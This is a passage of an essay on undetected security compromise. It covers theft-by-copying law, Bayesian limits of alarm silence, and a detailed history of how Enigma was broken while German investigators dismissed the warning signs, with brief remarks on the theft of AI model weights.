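# When defenders trusted secrets that were already lost: Enigma, the Manhattan Project and the security of AI model weights

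## How a secret can be lost without its owner noticing

An undetected compromise happens when an opponent gains access to a secret, or to the system that holds it, and the owner goes on treating it as safe. This has happened to governments and companies many times. During the Second World War, the German armed forces encrypted orders with Enigma, a cipher machine whose messages British codebreakers were reading, and Soviet spies obtained documents from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the atomic bomb. In recent decades, intruders have gone unnoticed in corporate and government networks for months or years.

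Developers of advanced AI now face a version of the same problem. Much of their valuable property is stored in computer files, which a thief could copy without removing the originals. The older cases are relevant to how confident anyone should be that this has not already happened, but ciphers, bomb designs and AI models differ enough that the comparison needs care.

### Copying and taking

A thief can photograph a document and leave it in place, so its owner may not notice the theft as he would notice a missing car. English judges considered the difference between taking a document and taking the information in it in *Oxford v Moss*, a case about a civil engineering student. *Stop thief*, by the law firm Macfarlanes, recounts that the student dishonestly got hold of his upcoming exam paper, read it and put it back. Prosecutors charged him with theft and lost. *Exam. 'preview' not criminal*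 (1978), a newspaper report of the judgment on Papers Past, explains that the paper was property under the Theft Act but the questions on it were not, and that the student had never intended to keep the paper.

A 1996 U.S. Senate committee report on industrial espionage asked whether a theft has occurred when someone downloads a company's source code but the owner "never lost possession of the original". The committee wanted a new law, and its report cites a 1988 study of 150 research and development companies, 48% of which had been victims of trade secret theft. Forty percent of those victims found out from their competitors.

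That figure covers only the companies that discovered a theft. A firm that had not noticed one would have reported none in good faith. Even fewer thefts become public, because companies prefer not to admit a theft that could depress their stock price or lose them government contracts, according to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1996). The committee's examples include Bill Gaede, an employee of two large computer companies, who copied microchip manufacturing specifications for almost a decade and sold them to China, Cuba and Iran.

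### Terms

Official glossaries define "compromise" in different ways. The entry *compromise* in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes two definitions: the disclosure of classified data to people without authorization, and a "judgment, based on the preponderance of the evidence", that a disclosure has occurred. Under the second definition, an undetected theft is not a compromise until someone concludes that it happened. ATIS's *compromise*, from a telecommunications standards body, covers "known or suspected" exposure and also includes codebreaking, where an opponent recovers the text of encrypted messages without stealing anything. Here the word means that an opponent has gained access to a secret or a protected system, whether or not the owner knows.

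Compartmentalization means giving each person only the information their job requires. NIST describes it as a way to control access more finely than a ranking such as "secret" and "top secret" allows. For example, two engineers with the same clearance may each see only their own half of a design. This limits what one spy can steal, but it probably also means fewer people can connect one odd event with another.

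Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. According to a 2024 report by the research organization RAND, they attract thieves because stealing them avoids the cost of training. Training GPT-4, a leading model of 2023, reportedly cost $78 million in computing. To run a stolen model, a thief would need only the weights, enough computers, and the model's architecture (the structure fixed before training), which he might be able to infer from the weights.

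Exfiltration is copying data out of a protected system without permission. OpenSSF's *Exfiltration* (2025), a glossary entry from an open-source security foundation, calls it an "unauthorized transfer", which could wrongly suggest that the owner no longer has the data. The weights of leading models take up terabytes, which RAND expects will make unauthorized copying easier to monitor or prevent. An engineer could memorize a model's architecture but not its weights.

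### Why a thief stays quiet

An owner who learns that an opponent has a password or cipher key (the changeable setting that sender and receiver share) will change it, which makes the stolen copy mostly useless. The thief therefore has good reason to hide the theft. *FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) models this situation as a game in which an attacker and a defender compete for a resource such as a key or an entire network. Either can move at any time, at a cost, and whoever moved last controls the resource. A player's score is the fraction of time in control minus the average cost of moving. Neither player sees the other's moves, so the defender learns who has been in control only when she makes a move of her own.

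Van Dijk and colleagues found that if the defender changes her keys at fixed intervals and the attacker can learn when the last change came, he can move right after each change and keep control most of the time. Random intervals remove that advantage. If the defender's moves take so few resources that she can make them very often, the attacker does best to give up. They advise designers to assume repeated total compromise, including theft of the keys, and to watch their systems closely, because any information about the opponent's moves helps.

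FlipIt fits a cipher key much better than model weights, because a defender in the game can always take the resource back. New passwords may stop the next theft of weights, but they don't remove a copy already on someone else's computers. RAND counts one certain leak of a leading model and a second that is open to argument, and regards such a leak as irreversible. The press reports it cites concern Meta's language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both leaks became known because the files turned up in public, and a state that wanted a model for its own use would have no reason to post it. Such a thief would still benefit from secrecy, even though the owner could not revoke the copy, because the way in would stay open for the next model and the victim would have no reason to retaliate or hurry.

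### Four beliefs that tend to merge

Suppose a company keeps a valuable formula in a safe and its managers say that the formula is secure. They could mean any of these:

1. No opponent can beat the protection.
2. No opponent has beaten it.
3. We would know if one had.
4. Our losses have other causes.

Each needs its own evidence. To show that no burglar can open the safe, the managers would have to test the lock and everything around it, since an excellent lock does not stop an employee who knows the combination. A poor safe may have stood untouched for years because nobody tried to open it. The managers would learn of a break-in from scratches, cameras or guards, and the thickness of the door would hardly matter. If a rival brings out a suspiciously similar product, they have to decide where it came from.

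That last judgment is harder than it looks from outside, because rivals do reach the same result independently. In a 1974 decision that senators quoted in the Congressional Record, the US Supreme Court thought it very likely that more than one person would make any given discovery. Managers who believe their losses have other causes are therefore often right. They go wrong when they use each belief to support the other. They reason that the safe is excellent, so the rival must have done its own research. Then they count the absence of any known theft as further proof that the safe is excellent, without having checked whether they would notice a burglar.

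### How much silence proves

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. Applied to an alarm that has not gone off, it reads:

P(theft | no alarm) = P(no alarm | theft) × P(theft) ÷ P(no alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". The following numbers are invented. Before looking at the alarm, a defender thinks there is a 20% chance that a theft has happened. The alarm's false-alarm rate is 5%, meaning it goes off in 5% of cases where there was no theft.

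Suppose thieves have robbed 200 of 1,000 defenders in this position. Among the other 800, the alarm goes off by mistake for 40 and stays silent for 760. If the alarm detects 30% of thefts, it goes off for 60 of the 200 victims and stays silent for 140. Of the 900 defenders who hear nothing, 140 are victims, so silence lowers the estimated probability that a defender has been robbed only slightly, from 20% to about 16%. If the alarm detects 90% of thefts, only 20 victims hear nothing, along with the same 760 who are safe, and the probability drops to about 3%.

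| Chance that the alarm detects a theft (invented) | Probability of theft after silence | Probability of theft after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 20% |
| 30% | 16% | 60% |
| 60% | 10% | 75% |
| 90% | 3% | 82% |

If an alarm is no more likely to go off during a theft than at any other time, its silence is no evidence that the secret is safe. Silence is only as reliable as everything between the theft and the person in charge, including the software, the staff who read its output, and whoever decides whether to investigate.

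The detection rate is hard to measure because a defender's record of caught thefts does not show how many he missed. He can stage thefts and count how many his staff notice, and RAND recommends that AI developers hire outside teams to simulate realistic attackers. Staged thefts give good evidence about how well he detects methods the testers know, but weaker evidence about whether he would detect a foreign intelligence service using its own methods.

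Many quiet months can make up for a poor alarm only if its chances of catching a thief are independent from month to month. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a thief is already inside, and that each month the alarm would have an independent 30% chance of catching him. After twelve silent months, the probability of theft falls to under 1%. But if half of all possible thefts would run through a channel that the alarm does not cover, the monthly chances are not independent, and the probability never falls below about 11%, however long the silence lasts.

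A detector may also have stopped working. In *Too good to be true*, Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) analyzed how a small chance of hidden failure weakens the evidence from a long run of agreeing results. Their main example is a police line-up. Witnesses are unreliable, so the more of them pick the same suspect without exception, the more likely it is that something about the line-up steered them. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 has such a bias, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence of guilt than three. They point out that ancient Jewish law had a similar rule, under which a defendant went free if all the judges found him guilty.

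The same thing can happen with silence. Suppose the alarm in the invented example has a 1% chance of being dead, in which case it stays quiet whatever happens. The probability of theft still falls to about 1% after one silent year, but it rises to about 4% after five and about 17% after ten, nearly back to where it began. A working alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate, checked monthly, should give about six false alarms in ten years. If the alarm has never gone off, it is most likely broken, and then the defender knows little more than he did at the start.

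### Explaining the evidence away

Even a good alarm helps only if someone believes it. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already thinks and to overlook evidence against it. The computer scientist Thimbleby (2016), in *Human factors and missed solutions to Enigma design weaknesses*, stresses that people do this unconsciously, which makes it very hard to notice in oneself. His own article at one stage contained 31 instances of "Engima" that neither he nor his reviewers had noticed. If the staff dismiss two out of every three alarms as coincidence, a detector that catches 90% of thefts performs like one that catches 30%, and the probability of theft after an apparently uneventful check goes back up to about 15%.

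Thimbleby applies the idea to Enigma. In 1941 Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the German submarines, suspected that the British were reading Enigma messages. The high command proposed other explanations, such as leaks or aerial reconnaissance, and so avoided facing that possibility. But confirmation bias does not fully explain the mistake. Thimbleby also notes that the Allies very rarely acted on a decrypted message without first arranging a cover story, for instance by sending an aircraft to fly over the target. The Germans therefore had real evidence for the wrong explanation, and an unbiased officer might have reached the same conclusion.

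The British made a similar mistake with their bombers. Crews came to believe that switching on their identification transmitters protected them from detection, because crews who had done so came home, and nobody asked about the crews who had not returned. Decrypted Enigma messages later showed that the Germans were using these transmissions to shoot bombers down.

Readers of history are prone to the opposite error, which Thimbleby calls hindsight bias. Anyone who knows that the British broke Enigma will find the warning signs obvious, but an officer in 1941 saw them mixed in with many other reports, most of which had innocent explanations. Judging defenders fairly requires asking what they believed at the time, what evidence had reached them, and how they explained it. How and when they learned the truth is a separate matter, and in several of the best-known cases they learned it only decades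 later, from the other side.

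## Why German cryptographers trusted Enigma, 1926 to 1940

The German navy adopted Enigma in 1926, the army in 1928 and the air force in 1935. All three depended on radio, so they needed a cipher that would stay secure even if an enemy recorded every message. They also had to expect that the enemy would eventually capture a machine. Copeland explains in *Enigma* that a captured machine was not enough to read a message, because the enemy would still have to find out which of an enormous number of settings the sender had used.

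Arthur Scherbius, the German engineer who invented Enigma, described its strength as a number from the beginning. *Cryptographic design flaws of early Enigma* (Ostwald, 2023) reports that in his 1918 patent he calculated that a machine with ten rotors would offer more than 95 trillion possibilities. That year the Imperial Naval Office asked for a trial in which a prototype enciphered the letter N 625 times in a row, under four slightly different settings. The four results looked completely different, and the navy was highly satisfied. The trial was a reasonable check for one serious fault, similar settings giving similar results, but it could not show what a codebreaker might do with a guessed word or a careless operator. Ratcliff's *Delusions of Intelligence* recounts that in the 1920s Scherbius's firm advertised more than 15 million million possible substitutions for each letter.

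### How the machine worked

Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of 26 lamps. One man typed the message and a second wrote down the letters that lit up, which a radio operator sent in Morse code. Each key press moved at least one rotor and sent a current along this route:

1. The current crossed the plugboard, a panel of sockets on the front of the machine. A cable between A and C swapped those letters, so pressing A had the effect of pressing C. Letters without a cable stayed as they were.
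2. It passed through three rotors, which were wheels with 26 contacts on each side and a fixed maze of wires between them. Each rotor could change the letter again.
3. It reached the reflector, whose wires joined 26 contacts in pairs, and went back through the rotors by a different path.
4. It crossed the plugboard a second time and lit a lamp.

The right-hand rotor moved one place with every key press, so the substitution changed with every letter. An operator who kept pressing O might see Q, M, P, W, A, J, Y and R. At a certain point in its rotation, the right-hand rotor also advanced the middle rotor, which eventually advanced the left-hand one.

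The reflector made the machine convenient. If O became Q at some setting, then Q became O at the same setting, so the recipient only had to set up his own machine the same way and type in the ciphertext. Willi Korn, the engineer who patented the reflector in 1926, believed that sending the current through the rotors twice would also make the cipher stronger. Ostwald calls this a fatal miscalculation. Three rotors have 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 positions with or without a reflector, and each position produces a single substitution alphabet, even if the current passes through the rotors twice. The reflector also introduced a regularity, because the current could not return along the path it had taken and so no letter ever enciphered to itself.

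Sender and recipient set up their machines from printed tables that covered a month. The entry for each day, the daily key, listed which rotors to use and in what order, which letters to join on the plugboard, and where to fix a lettered ring on each rotor. Each message needed its own starting position for the rotors, called the message setting. If all of a day's messages had started at the same position, their first letters would have formed one simple substitution cipher, their second letters another, and so on. Polish codebreakers working in France in 1940 exploited this weakness to solve the Swiss army's Enigma.

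The sender had to tell the recipient which message setting he had chosen. From the autumn of 1938, senders in the German army and air force did this by picking two groups of three letters, for example VAK and RBG. The sender turned the rotors to VAK and typed RBGRBG, which might come out as PRUKAC. Then he turned the rotors to RBG and typed the message. He sent VAK unenciphered, followed by PRUKAC and the enciphered text. The recipient turned his rotors to VAK, typed PRUKAC and saw RBGRBG light up, so he turned his rotors to RBG to decipher the message. The sender typed the setting twice because radio reception was often poor and the repetition let the recipient check it.

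### The number of keys

The key space is the number of possible keys. With the most common wartime version of the machine, a codebreaker who knew the rotor wiring faced three main unknowns. The first was which three of the five available rotors the operator had used and in what order, which gave 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 possibilities. The second was the rotors' starting position, which could be any of 17,576. The third was which ten pairs of letters the operator had joined on the plugboard.

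To count the plugboard settings, Codes and Ciphers' *Counting the Possible Plugboard Settings* imagines ten cables of different colors. The red cable can join any 2 of 26 letters, the blue one any 2 of the remaining 24, and so on down to the tenth cable, which has 8 letters left to choose from. The colors make no difference to the cipher, so the product has to be divided by the number of ways of arranging ten colors:

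26! ÷ (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250

An exclamation mark here means the product of all whole numbers up to the one shown. The whole key space is then:

60 × 17,576 × 150,738,274,937,250 ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁰

A machine that tried a million keys a second would need about five million years to try them all. Miller (2019), in *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma*, counts more keys, about 10²³, because he includes the ring positions. He quotes a German cryptographer who examined the matter and considered a solution "so far removed from practical possibility" that Enigma was virtually unbreakable if the Germans distributed the keys correctly.

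### Why the number misled

A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another throughout a message. It has 26! keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, or some 2.5 million times as many as Enigma's 1.6 × 10²⁰. Yet puzzle solvers break such ciphers by hand, because they can work out which symbol stands for E before they know anything about the others.

The size of a key space therefore measures only the work of a codebreaker who tries complete keys one after another. A bicycle lock with four dials of ten digits has 10,000 combinations, but if each dial clicks when it reaches the right digit, a thief needs at most 40 attempts. Enigma's strength depended on whether a codebreaker could tell that the rotor settings were right without also having the plugboard right.

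Almost all of the key space came from the plugboard, which Ostwald considers only slightly more than an "illusory complication". The number of settings could even mislead a designer about security. By Miller's figures, it is highest with 11 cables, and with 13 it is about a nineteenth of what it is with ten. But the early Polish methods relied on letters that had no cable, and 13 cables would have left none. Ostwald argues that it was the number of letters swapped that hindered those attacks, and that using ten cables from the start would have defeated the first of them.

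Because of the reflector, Enigma never enciphered a letter to itself, which gave codebreakers another weakness to exploit, regardless of the size of the key space. It helped them place a crib, a guessed piece of the original message. German weather stations, for example, regularly began their reports with "Wetter fuer die Nacht" ("weather for the night"). A codebreaker could slide such a phrase along under the enciphered text and rule out every position where a letter of the crib fell under the same letter in the cipher text.

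In a wrong position, each letter of the crib has roughly a 25 in 26 chance of avoiding such a clash. A ten-letter crib avoids one about 68% of the time, so the test rules out only about a third of the wrong positions. For a 50-letter crib the chance is (25/26)⁵⁰, or about 14%. If the phrase could begin at any of 100 places in a message, the codebreaker would be left with the right one and, on average, about 14 wrong ones before trying any keys.

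### The Polish break

In late 1932 Marian Rejewski, a young mathematician at the Polish Cipher Bureau in Warsaw, found a way to separate the effect of the rotors from that of the plugboard. The daily key then gave every operator on a network the same rotor position for enciphering message settings. Starting from that position, each operator typed his own three-letter setting twice, as in RBGRBG. The first and fourth letters of the result were therefore the same letter enciphered three steps apart.

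Rejewski did not know what that letter was, but with about sixty messages from one day he could work out which fourth letter went with each first letter. Suppose that when the first letter was A the fourth was Q, when the first was Q the fourth was F, and when the first was F the fourth was A. These letters form a closed chain of three, and the rest of the alphabet falls into other chains. A different plugboard setting would change the letters in the chains but not the chains' lengths, because the plugboard only relabels the letters that enter and leave the rotors.

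The pattern of lengths therefore depended only on the rotors, and AirVectors' *British Codebreakers In World War II* calls it a "fingerprint". Three rotors allowed 6 × 17,576 = 105,456 arrangements, few enough for the Poles to catalogue. The six plugboard cables the Germans were then using multiplied the key space by about 100 billion but did not protect against this attack.

The Poles needed more than mathematics to break Enigma. To work out how the rotors were wired, Rejewski used key tables for September and October 1932 that French intelligence had bought from Hans-Thilo Schmidt, an employee of the German army's cipher branch. He later called them the "decisive factor". He also had to guess how the plugboard connected to the first rotor, and correctly tried alphabetical order. The British codebreaker Dillwyn Knox could not work out this connection until the Poles told him the answer in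 1939. So the military Enigma was hard to break, and it was reasonable for the Germans to think so.

The Poles read German army messages regularly from 1933, using replica Enigmas from a Warsaw factory. In early 1938 they were decoding about 75% of the Enigma messages they intercepted. In September the army and air force began letting operators choose their own starting positions, like VAK in the example above, and the Polish methods immediately stopped working.

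But the Germans still had their operators type the message setting twice, and within weeks the Poles had two new attacks based on that repetition. One used sheets of paper with about 1,000 holes each, which showed where certain repeated letters were possible. The other used the *bomba*, a machine that linked six replica Enigmas and did in about two hours what would have taken a person 200 hours. Six of these machines were running by mid-November.

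In December 1938 the Germans nearly stopped the Poles with a change that looks minor in the key space. They added two rotors to the original three, which raised the number of possible rotor orders from 6 to 60. The Poles could not make enough replica rotors or perforated sheets to test them all, and from then on they could read army and air force messages only on days when the three old rotors were in the machine, about one day in ten. They were able to work out the wiring of the new rotors because the Nazi party's intelligence service had kept the old procedure after everyone else dropped it. In January 1939 the Germans also began to use more plugboard cables, which made the *bomba* even less effective.

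### The bombe

In July 1939, with war approaching, the Poles showed British and French codebreakers everything they had. Knox pointed out that the Germans might stop doubling the message setting at any moment. After the meeting, Alan Turing designed the bombe, a machine that used cribs to attack the text of the message itself.

Turing explained the method with a crib that meant "no additions to preliminary report". Lining it up against the cipher text showed that the machine had turned E into A at the 5th letter, I into A at the 23rd, and E into I at the 10th. Because Enigma's substitutions worked in both directions, these letters form a loop from E to A to I and back to E.

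The codebreaker did not know which letters had entered the rotors, because the plugboard had swapped them first. If *x* is E's unknown plugboard partner, the rotors must turn *x* into A's partner at the 5th position, A's partner into I's partner at the 23rd, and I's partner back into *x* at the 10th. The bombe wired replica Enigmas, built without plugboards, into the same loop. If a guess for *x* went in and a different letter came out, either the rotor arrangement or the guess was wrong, regardless of the other plugboard connections.

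There were only 26 possible values of *x*. For a wrong rotor arrangement, each value had about a 1 in 26 chance of coming back unchanged by accident, so a single loop eliminated very little. If a crib had three loops that all passed through E, a wrong arrangement had about a 1 in 676 chance of surviving, which would leave about 1,560 false results across all the rotor arrangements. A fourth loop would reduce them to about 60. Clerks tested each result by hand to see whether it turned the rest of the message into German. A correct result also revealed E's partner, and the partners of the other letters in the loops followed from it.

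| Part of the key | Possible settings | What the bombe had to try |
|---|---|---|
| Choice and order of rotors | 60 | 60 |
| Rotor positions | 17,576 | 17,576 |
| Ten plugboard pairs | 150,738,274,937,250 | 26 |
| Total | about 1.6 × 10²⁰ | about 27 million |

A row of electric machines could work through about a million rotor arrangements, with 26 guesses at each. The British installed the first of these machines, called bombes, at Bletchley Park, their codebreaking headquarters, on 18 March 1940. A later model held 36 replica Enigmas and could usually test three rotor orders at once.

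The bombe relied on cribs, which were guesses at what a German message contained, and to make them the codebreakers had to have read many similar messages. Copeland regards the work they did by hand from January 1940, with perforated sheets of the Polish kind, as essential to the bombe's success. If the Germans had shut them out completely before then, the bombe would have had far fewer cribs to work with.

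### The Wicher affair

The Germans got a warning in the autumn of 1939. When they invaded Poland, the Polish Cipher Bureau evacuated the mathematicians who had solved Enigma and destroyed many of its records, but it left some papers and people behind. Meyer's *Der Fall WICHER*, a formerly top-secret study for the US National Security Agency (NSA), reconstructs what the Germans learned. It is based largely on the work of TICOM, the Anglo-American teams that seized German codebreaking records and questioned staff from 1945. The Germans also discovered the Polish cover name, "Wicher".

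The Germans found decrypts of their own messages among the Polish papers. One officer remembered three from a German cruiser off Spain in 1937, although he had joined the army's codebreaking service later and was vague about details. A group of captured Polish codebreakers said under interrogation that they had broken Enigma. The Germans also learned that the Warsaw bureau had contained a section with extraordinary security, and that two mathematics students from Poznań had drawn exceptionally large salaries.

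The Germans still didn't learn how the Poles had broken Enigma. The Poles had strictly compartmentalized the work, so the officers who talked didn't know the details, and the young mathematicians who did were abroad.

German investigators then reviewed the machine and found that typing the message setting twice was a weakness, because in some special cases an enemy could use it to recover the keys. They doubted that the Poles had done so, since the attack would have required either a special deciphering machine or a long operation with punched-card equipment. They decided that the decrypts could have come from depths, the codebreakers' term for several messages enciphered at the same settings, in this case by careless operators. That would have been an operating error and no reason to distrust Enigma itself.

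The investigators were right that attacking the 1938 procedure required special machinery, but they did not realize that the Poles had built six such machines. They also overestimated the difficulty of attacking the procedure used before September 1938, when an ordinary day's traffic had given Rejewski what he needed. Meyer suspects that senior German cryptographers were reluctant to believe that a handful of young Poles had done something they could not do themselves.

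A better reason to stay calm was that the evidence concerned the past. Since 1937 the Germans had changed the procedure, added two rotors and increased the number of plugboard cables. Anyone who concluded that these changes had shut the Poles out would have been right for about nine days in ten, but could not have known that the Poles had since given their methods to two countries with much greater resources.

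Rivalry also kept the evidence from some of the people who should have assessed it. An army captain named Kempe took charge of the Polish documents. He was on bad terms with Wilhelm Fenner, who ran codebreaking for the armed forces high command. Kempe told Fenner only that the papers clearly showed the Poles had broken Enigma, and Fenner never saw them. Fenner had helped design the plugboard, and even after the war he would not state as a fact that the Poles had succeeded.

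After France fell in 1940, the Germans searched there and in Belgium for signs that the French had broken Enigma too. They found none, but the French had destroyed or removed most of the relevant files, and the Germans had captured none of their codebreakers. A few documents in Paris showed that around 1931 to 1933 a man inside the German high command had sold the French information about the keys of a different German cipher. The Germans never traced him. He resembles Schmidt, who had sold the French the Enigma tables, though Meyer does not name him.

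As well as explaining away the problem, the Germans changed how they used Enigma. On 1 May 1940 the army and air force stopped enciphering the message setting twice, which made the perforated sheets useless against every network but one. Meyer writes that they also went from six plugboard pairs to ten at about this time. Other accounts suggest a less uniform change. Copeland writes that the number rose to between seven and ten pairs in January 1939, and Miller reports that keys recovered in 1940 used anything from six to eleven cables, with ten becoming standard in 1941.

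The repair came too late to shut the British out for long. By 20 May they were reading air force messages again, because lazy operators did not reset their rotors properly and began each message at or near the position where the last one had ended. By the summer the bombes were helping as well.

The Germans had repaired the weakness they found without allowing for what the Poles might already have learned through it. If the Poles had been reading Enigma for years, they must have known how the rotors were wired, yet Miller notes that the Germans never changed the wiring during the war. Changing it would have meant replacing the rotors of every machine in the middle of a campaign, and might have gained only a little time, because the British captured several intact machines in Norway that May. But an investigator who accepted the decrypts as genuine would at least have had to consider it. The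 Germans saw no sign that anyone was still reading their messages, so they dropped the matter until 1942, when they began to question Polish prisoners again.

### Numbers in place of tests

Ratcliff argues that the huge number of possible substitutions and their random appearance "implied extraordinary security" to people who lived in an age of punched cards. The title of Ratcliff (2003), *How Statistics Led the Germans to Believe Enigma Secure*, summarizes the argument, and its subtitle attributes the mistake to neglect of "the practical mathematics of cipher machines". On this view, the Germans calculated how long it would take to try every key and relied on the answer instead of testing how their own operators used the machine.

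The history of the machine supports much of this, but the Germans did not judge Enigma's security only by its number of settings. In February 1928 officials from the defense ministry, including Fenner, met the manufacturer to settle the design of the plugboard. Ostwald reports that they rejected a version with about 10²⁶ possible settings for one with about 10¹⁴, knowingly giving up "these astronomical numbers" because the simpler board was easier to use. The new board also joined letters only in mutual pairs, which mattered more than the loss of settings. A codebreaker who found that A was connected to P, for example, also knew that P was connected to A. Copeland calls this pairing a "fatal simplification". The Germans also knew how to break the commercial Enigma, which had no plugboard, so they understood that a rotor machine could fail.

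The belief that mattered most in 1939 was that breaking into Enigma would take the enemy too much work. The investigators had found a real way in and dismissed it for that reason. A large key space encourages this belief, but the belief also depends on an estimate of the enemy's talent, machines and determination, and the investigators' estimate was badly wrong. Ratcliff's broader claim in *Delusions of Intelligence*, that the failure lay more in the German organization than in the machine, therefore explains more than the statistics do.

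*German Mathematicians and Cryptology in WWII* (Weierud and Zabell, 2019) identifies many people who could have corrected the mistake. Three of the mathematicians who worked on codes and ciphers during the war later became presidents of the German Mathematical Society. But in 1936, four years after Rejewski broke Enigma, Germany had no professional mathematicians working as codebreakers, except arguably at the Foreign Office. The armed forces high command hired its first, Erich Hüttenhain, in 1937. He and a colleague soon found they could solve a message from a new teleprinter cipher machine within two days.

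The army had no unit devoted solely to the security of its own communications until the autumn of 1939. It recruited the unit's staff largely from the statistical offices of insurance companies. Three of the early members, Carl Boehm, Hans Pietsch and Friedrich Steinberg, apparently had no experience with ciphers. Yet after the Polish discoveries, they needed a few months at most to recognize the danger of the doubled message setting, which the army had overlooked for almost a decade. Their work brought about the change of May 1940.

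The British were slow as well. They began to recruit academics for codebreaking in 1937 and 1938, and still needed the Poles to explain the army Enigma to them. But once the mathematicians arrived, Bletchley Park brought them together and gave them real messages to work on. Germany, by contrast, had six major cryptologic organizations, serving the armed forces high command, the army, the navy, the air force, the Foreign Office and the Nazi leadership, and they mostly did not cooperate.

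This division caused specific failures. It was one reason the party's intelligence service was still using the old procedure in late 1938, when the Poles recovered the wiring of the new rotors. One network kept using the doubled message setting into the Norwegian campaign of 1940, after the army had recognized the danger, and the navy used it in several cases until mid-1944. According to Meyer, the navy's high command apparently did not know about the Wicher affair, although it sent representatives to some of the interrogations of Polish prisoners in 1943.

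Weierud and Zabell draw partly on what German mathematicians told Allied interrogators after the defeat, when it suited them to blame their officers. But the late hiring dates do not depend on that testimony, and several of the men made the same complaint. Walter Fricke, an astronomer who joined the army's codebreakers in 1941, said that he and his colleagues had always wanted to attack German messages as they would foreign ones. The army never let them see any German messages. Their work on Soviet ciphers had taught them how much this mattered. Fricke said those systems were secure if properly used, but the cryptographers in Moscow would have been very unhappy to see how their own operators used them.

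## German investigations of Enigma, 1941 to 1945

After the changes of May 1940, German officers kept questioning Enigma's security until the end of the war. Admiral Dönitz ordered several of the inquiries himself, according to StrategyPage's *Book Review* of Dermot Turing's *The Enigma Traitors* (2024). The Germans never gave up the machine, but they responded to the evidence by changing keys, adding parts and keeping important orders off the radio, mostly to protect themselves against spies and captured documents.

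### The navy's review and the fourth rotor

In May 1941 the British found and sank the battleship *Bismarck*. Convoys were also steering around the groups of U-boats (submarines) that lay in wait for them, and from August Bletchley Park could read messages in the navy's main key for home waters. According to *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, the Germans blamed the loss of the *Bismarck* on loose talk and secret agents, and thought the convoys were escaping because the British had good detection devices, such as radar. The navy reviewed its cipher security that October and concluded that there were no problems. Mulligan (1985) examines this review in *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941*.

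The navy strengthened the machine anyway. On 1 February 1942 the U-boats began using an Enigma with a fourth rotor, which multiplied the number of rotor positions by 26. According to Crypto Museum's *Enigma M4*, Bletchley Park then could not read any U-boat traffic until the British captured new key documents. The codebreakers began reading the messages again in December, at first with delays, and by late March 1943 with little interruption.

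If convoys avoided the U-boats less often after the blackout began on 1 February, that might have led the navy to ask what had changed that day. But the United States had just entered the war, and the U-boats were finding so many unprotected ships off its coast that comparing the two periods would have been hard.

### Visited rendezvous and a warning from Washington

U-boats on long patrols refueled at sea, and headquarters arranged the meeting places by radio. From May 1943 the Allies had enough ships and aircraft to attack these meetings regularly. By August they had destroyed nearly all the supply U-boats. About half of the U-boats that reached Caribbean and Brazilian waters that summer did not return.

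*German Fears of the Compromise of Their Naval Cipher*, part of a US Navy history, describes one emergency rendezvous off Brazil. An aircraft had damaged U-604, and on 1 August U-185 radioed where the two boats would meet. The Allies read the message the same day. On 4 August the German navy's codebreaking service, the B-Dienst, reported that a U-boat was lying motionless near the meeting place. Headquarters suggested arranging the next attempt with disguised map references and special settings that only officers held. The Allies needed eight days to read the proposal that followed.

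The navy found that Allied forces had turned up at every U-boat rendezvous between 3 and 11 August, a marked change from earlier months. Meyer writes that the investigators considered whether the enemy had broken Enigma, but treated the idea as only "tentative".

On 10 August, in the middle of that run of encounters, the Germans received a warning through Switzerland. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy* (2014) reproduces the text, which said that the Americans had been deciphering orders to U-boats for several months and that "all commands are read". The source given was a Swiss-American in a high position in the US Navy Department. Meyer reports that the Abwehr, German military intelligence, regarded this person as its best agent in Washington. The source may instead have been someone who talked to Swiss officials, who then told the Germans. In its war diary for that day, the naval staff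 called the claim "very improbable" but added that a careful investigation was under way "again".

The navy's cipher security department replied that continuous reading was out of the question. It thought the Allies might have recovered cipher documents from a sunken U-boat, so it ordered a change of keys with the codeword "Andromeda". A wartime example shows how such an order worked:

1. Every ship carried a sealed envelope marked PERSEUS. On the order, an officer opened it and found the word DANZIG.
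2. D is the fourth letter of the alphabet, so he added 4 to the number of each rotor, counting from 1 again after 8. Rotors 2, 7 and 5 became 6, 3 and 1.
3. He used A, N and Z to shift the three ring settings.
4. I is the ninth letter, so he moved every letter on the plugboard nine places. A cable between A and F now joined J and O.

An enemy who had stolen the printed keys but not the envelope would have had to try 8 rotor orders and 26 sets of plugboard connections. Without any key, he would have faced 336 rotor orders and about 140 trillion plugboard settings. The codeword therefore gave modest protection against theft but none against codebreakers who worked out each day's key from the messages, because they could find the altered key in the same way.

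The diagnosis also fitted the warning poorly. Captured key lists expired, so the Allies could have read every order for several months only if they had kept capturing new lists. The armed forces' cipher experts could not point this out because their department at the high command did not learn of the report. A 1940 order from Hitler had restricted secret information to those who needed it.

Other hints led nowhere. Hans Werner Kraus, a U-boat commander whom the Americans had captured off Rio de Janeiro, hid a message in a letter that September, blaming "betrayal in radio control" because the enemy had known about a meeting point. An Allied prisoner in North Africa said that the British and Americans shared a very large "park" of punched-card machines, probably a garbled reference to Bletchley Park. Nobody followed this up. Late in 1943 a German officer who had escaped in North Africa described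 a large American deciphering organization with similar machines, but the Germans could not confirm his story.

### The Polish prisoners

The army went back to its older evidence in the same year. General Erich Fellgiebel, who headed the signal corps, ordered new interrogations of Polish cryptanalysts. Hans Pietsch, who had helped find the weakness in the doubled message setting, went to a camp in Hamburg to question a major and a lieutenant colonel. The Germans had arrested both men in France in 1940 without realizing that the two had held senior posts in the Warsaw cipher bureau.

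Meyer found two conflicting accounts. Otto Buggisch, an army cryptanalyst, recalled that the officers talked willingly, because after so many years secrecy seemed pointless to them. Colonel Mettig, who had run the army's codebreaking until June 1943, said they refused to talk. He complained that the Abwehr had first kept them together for several days, which let them agree on a story.

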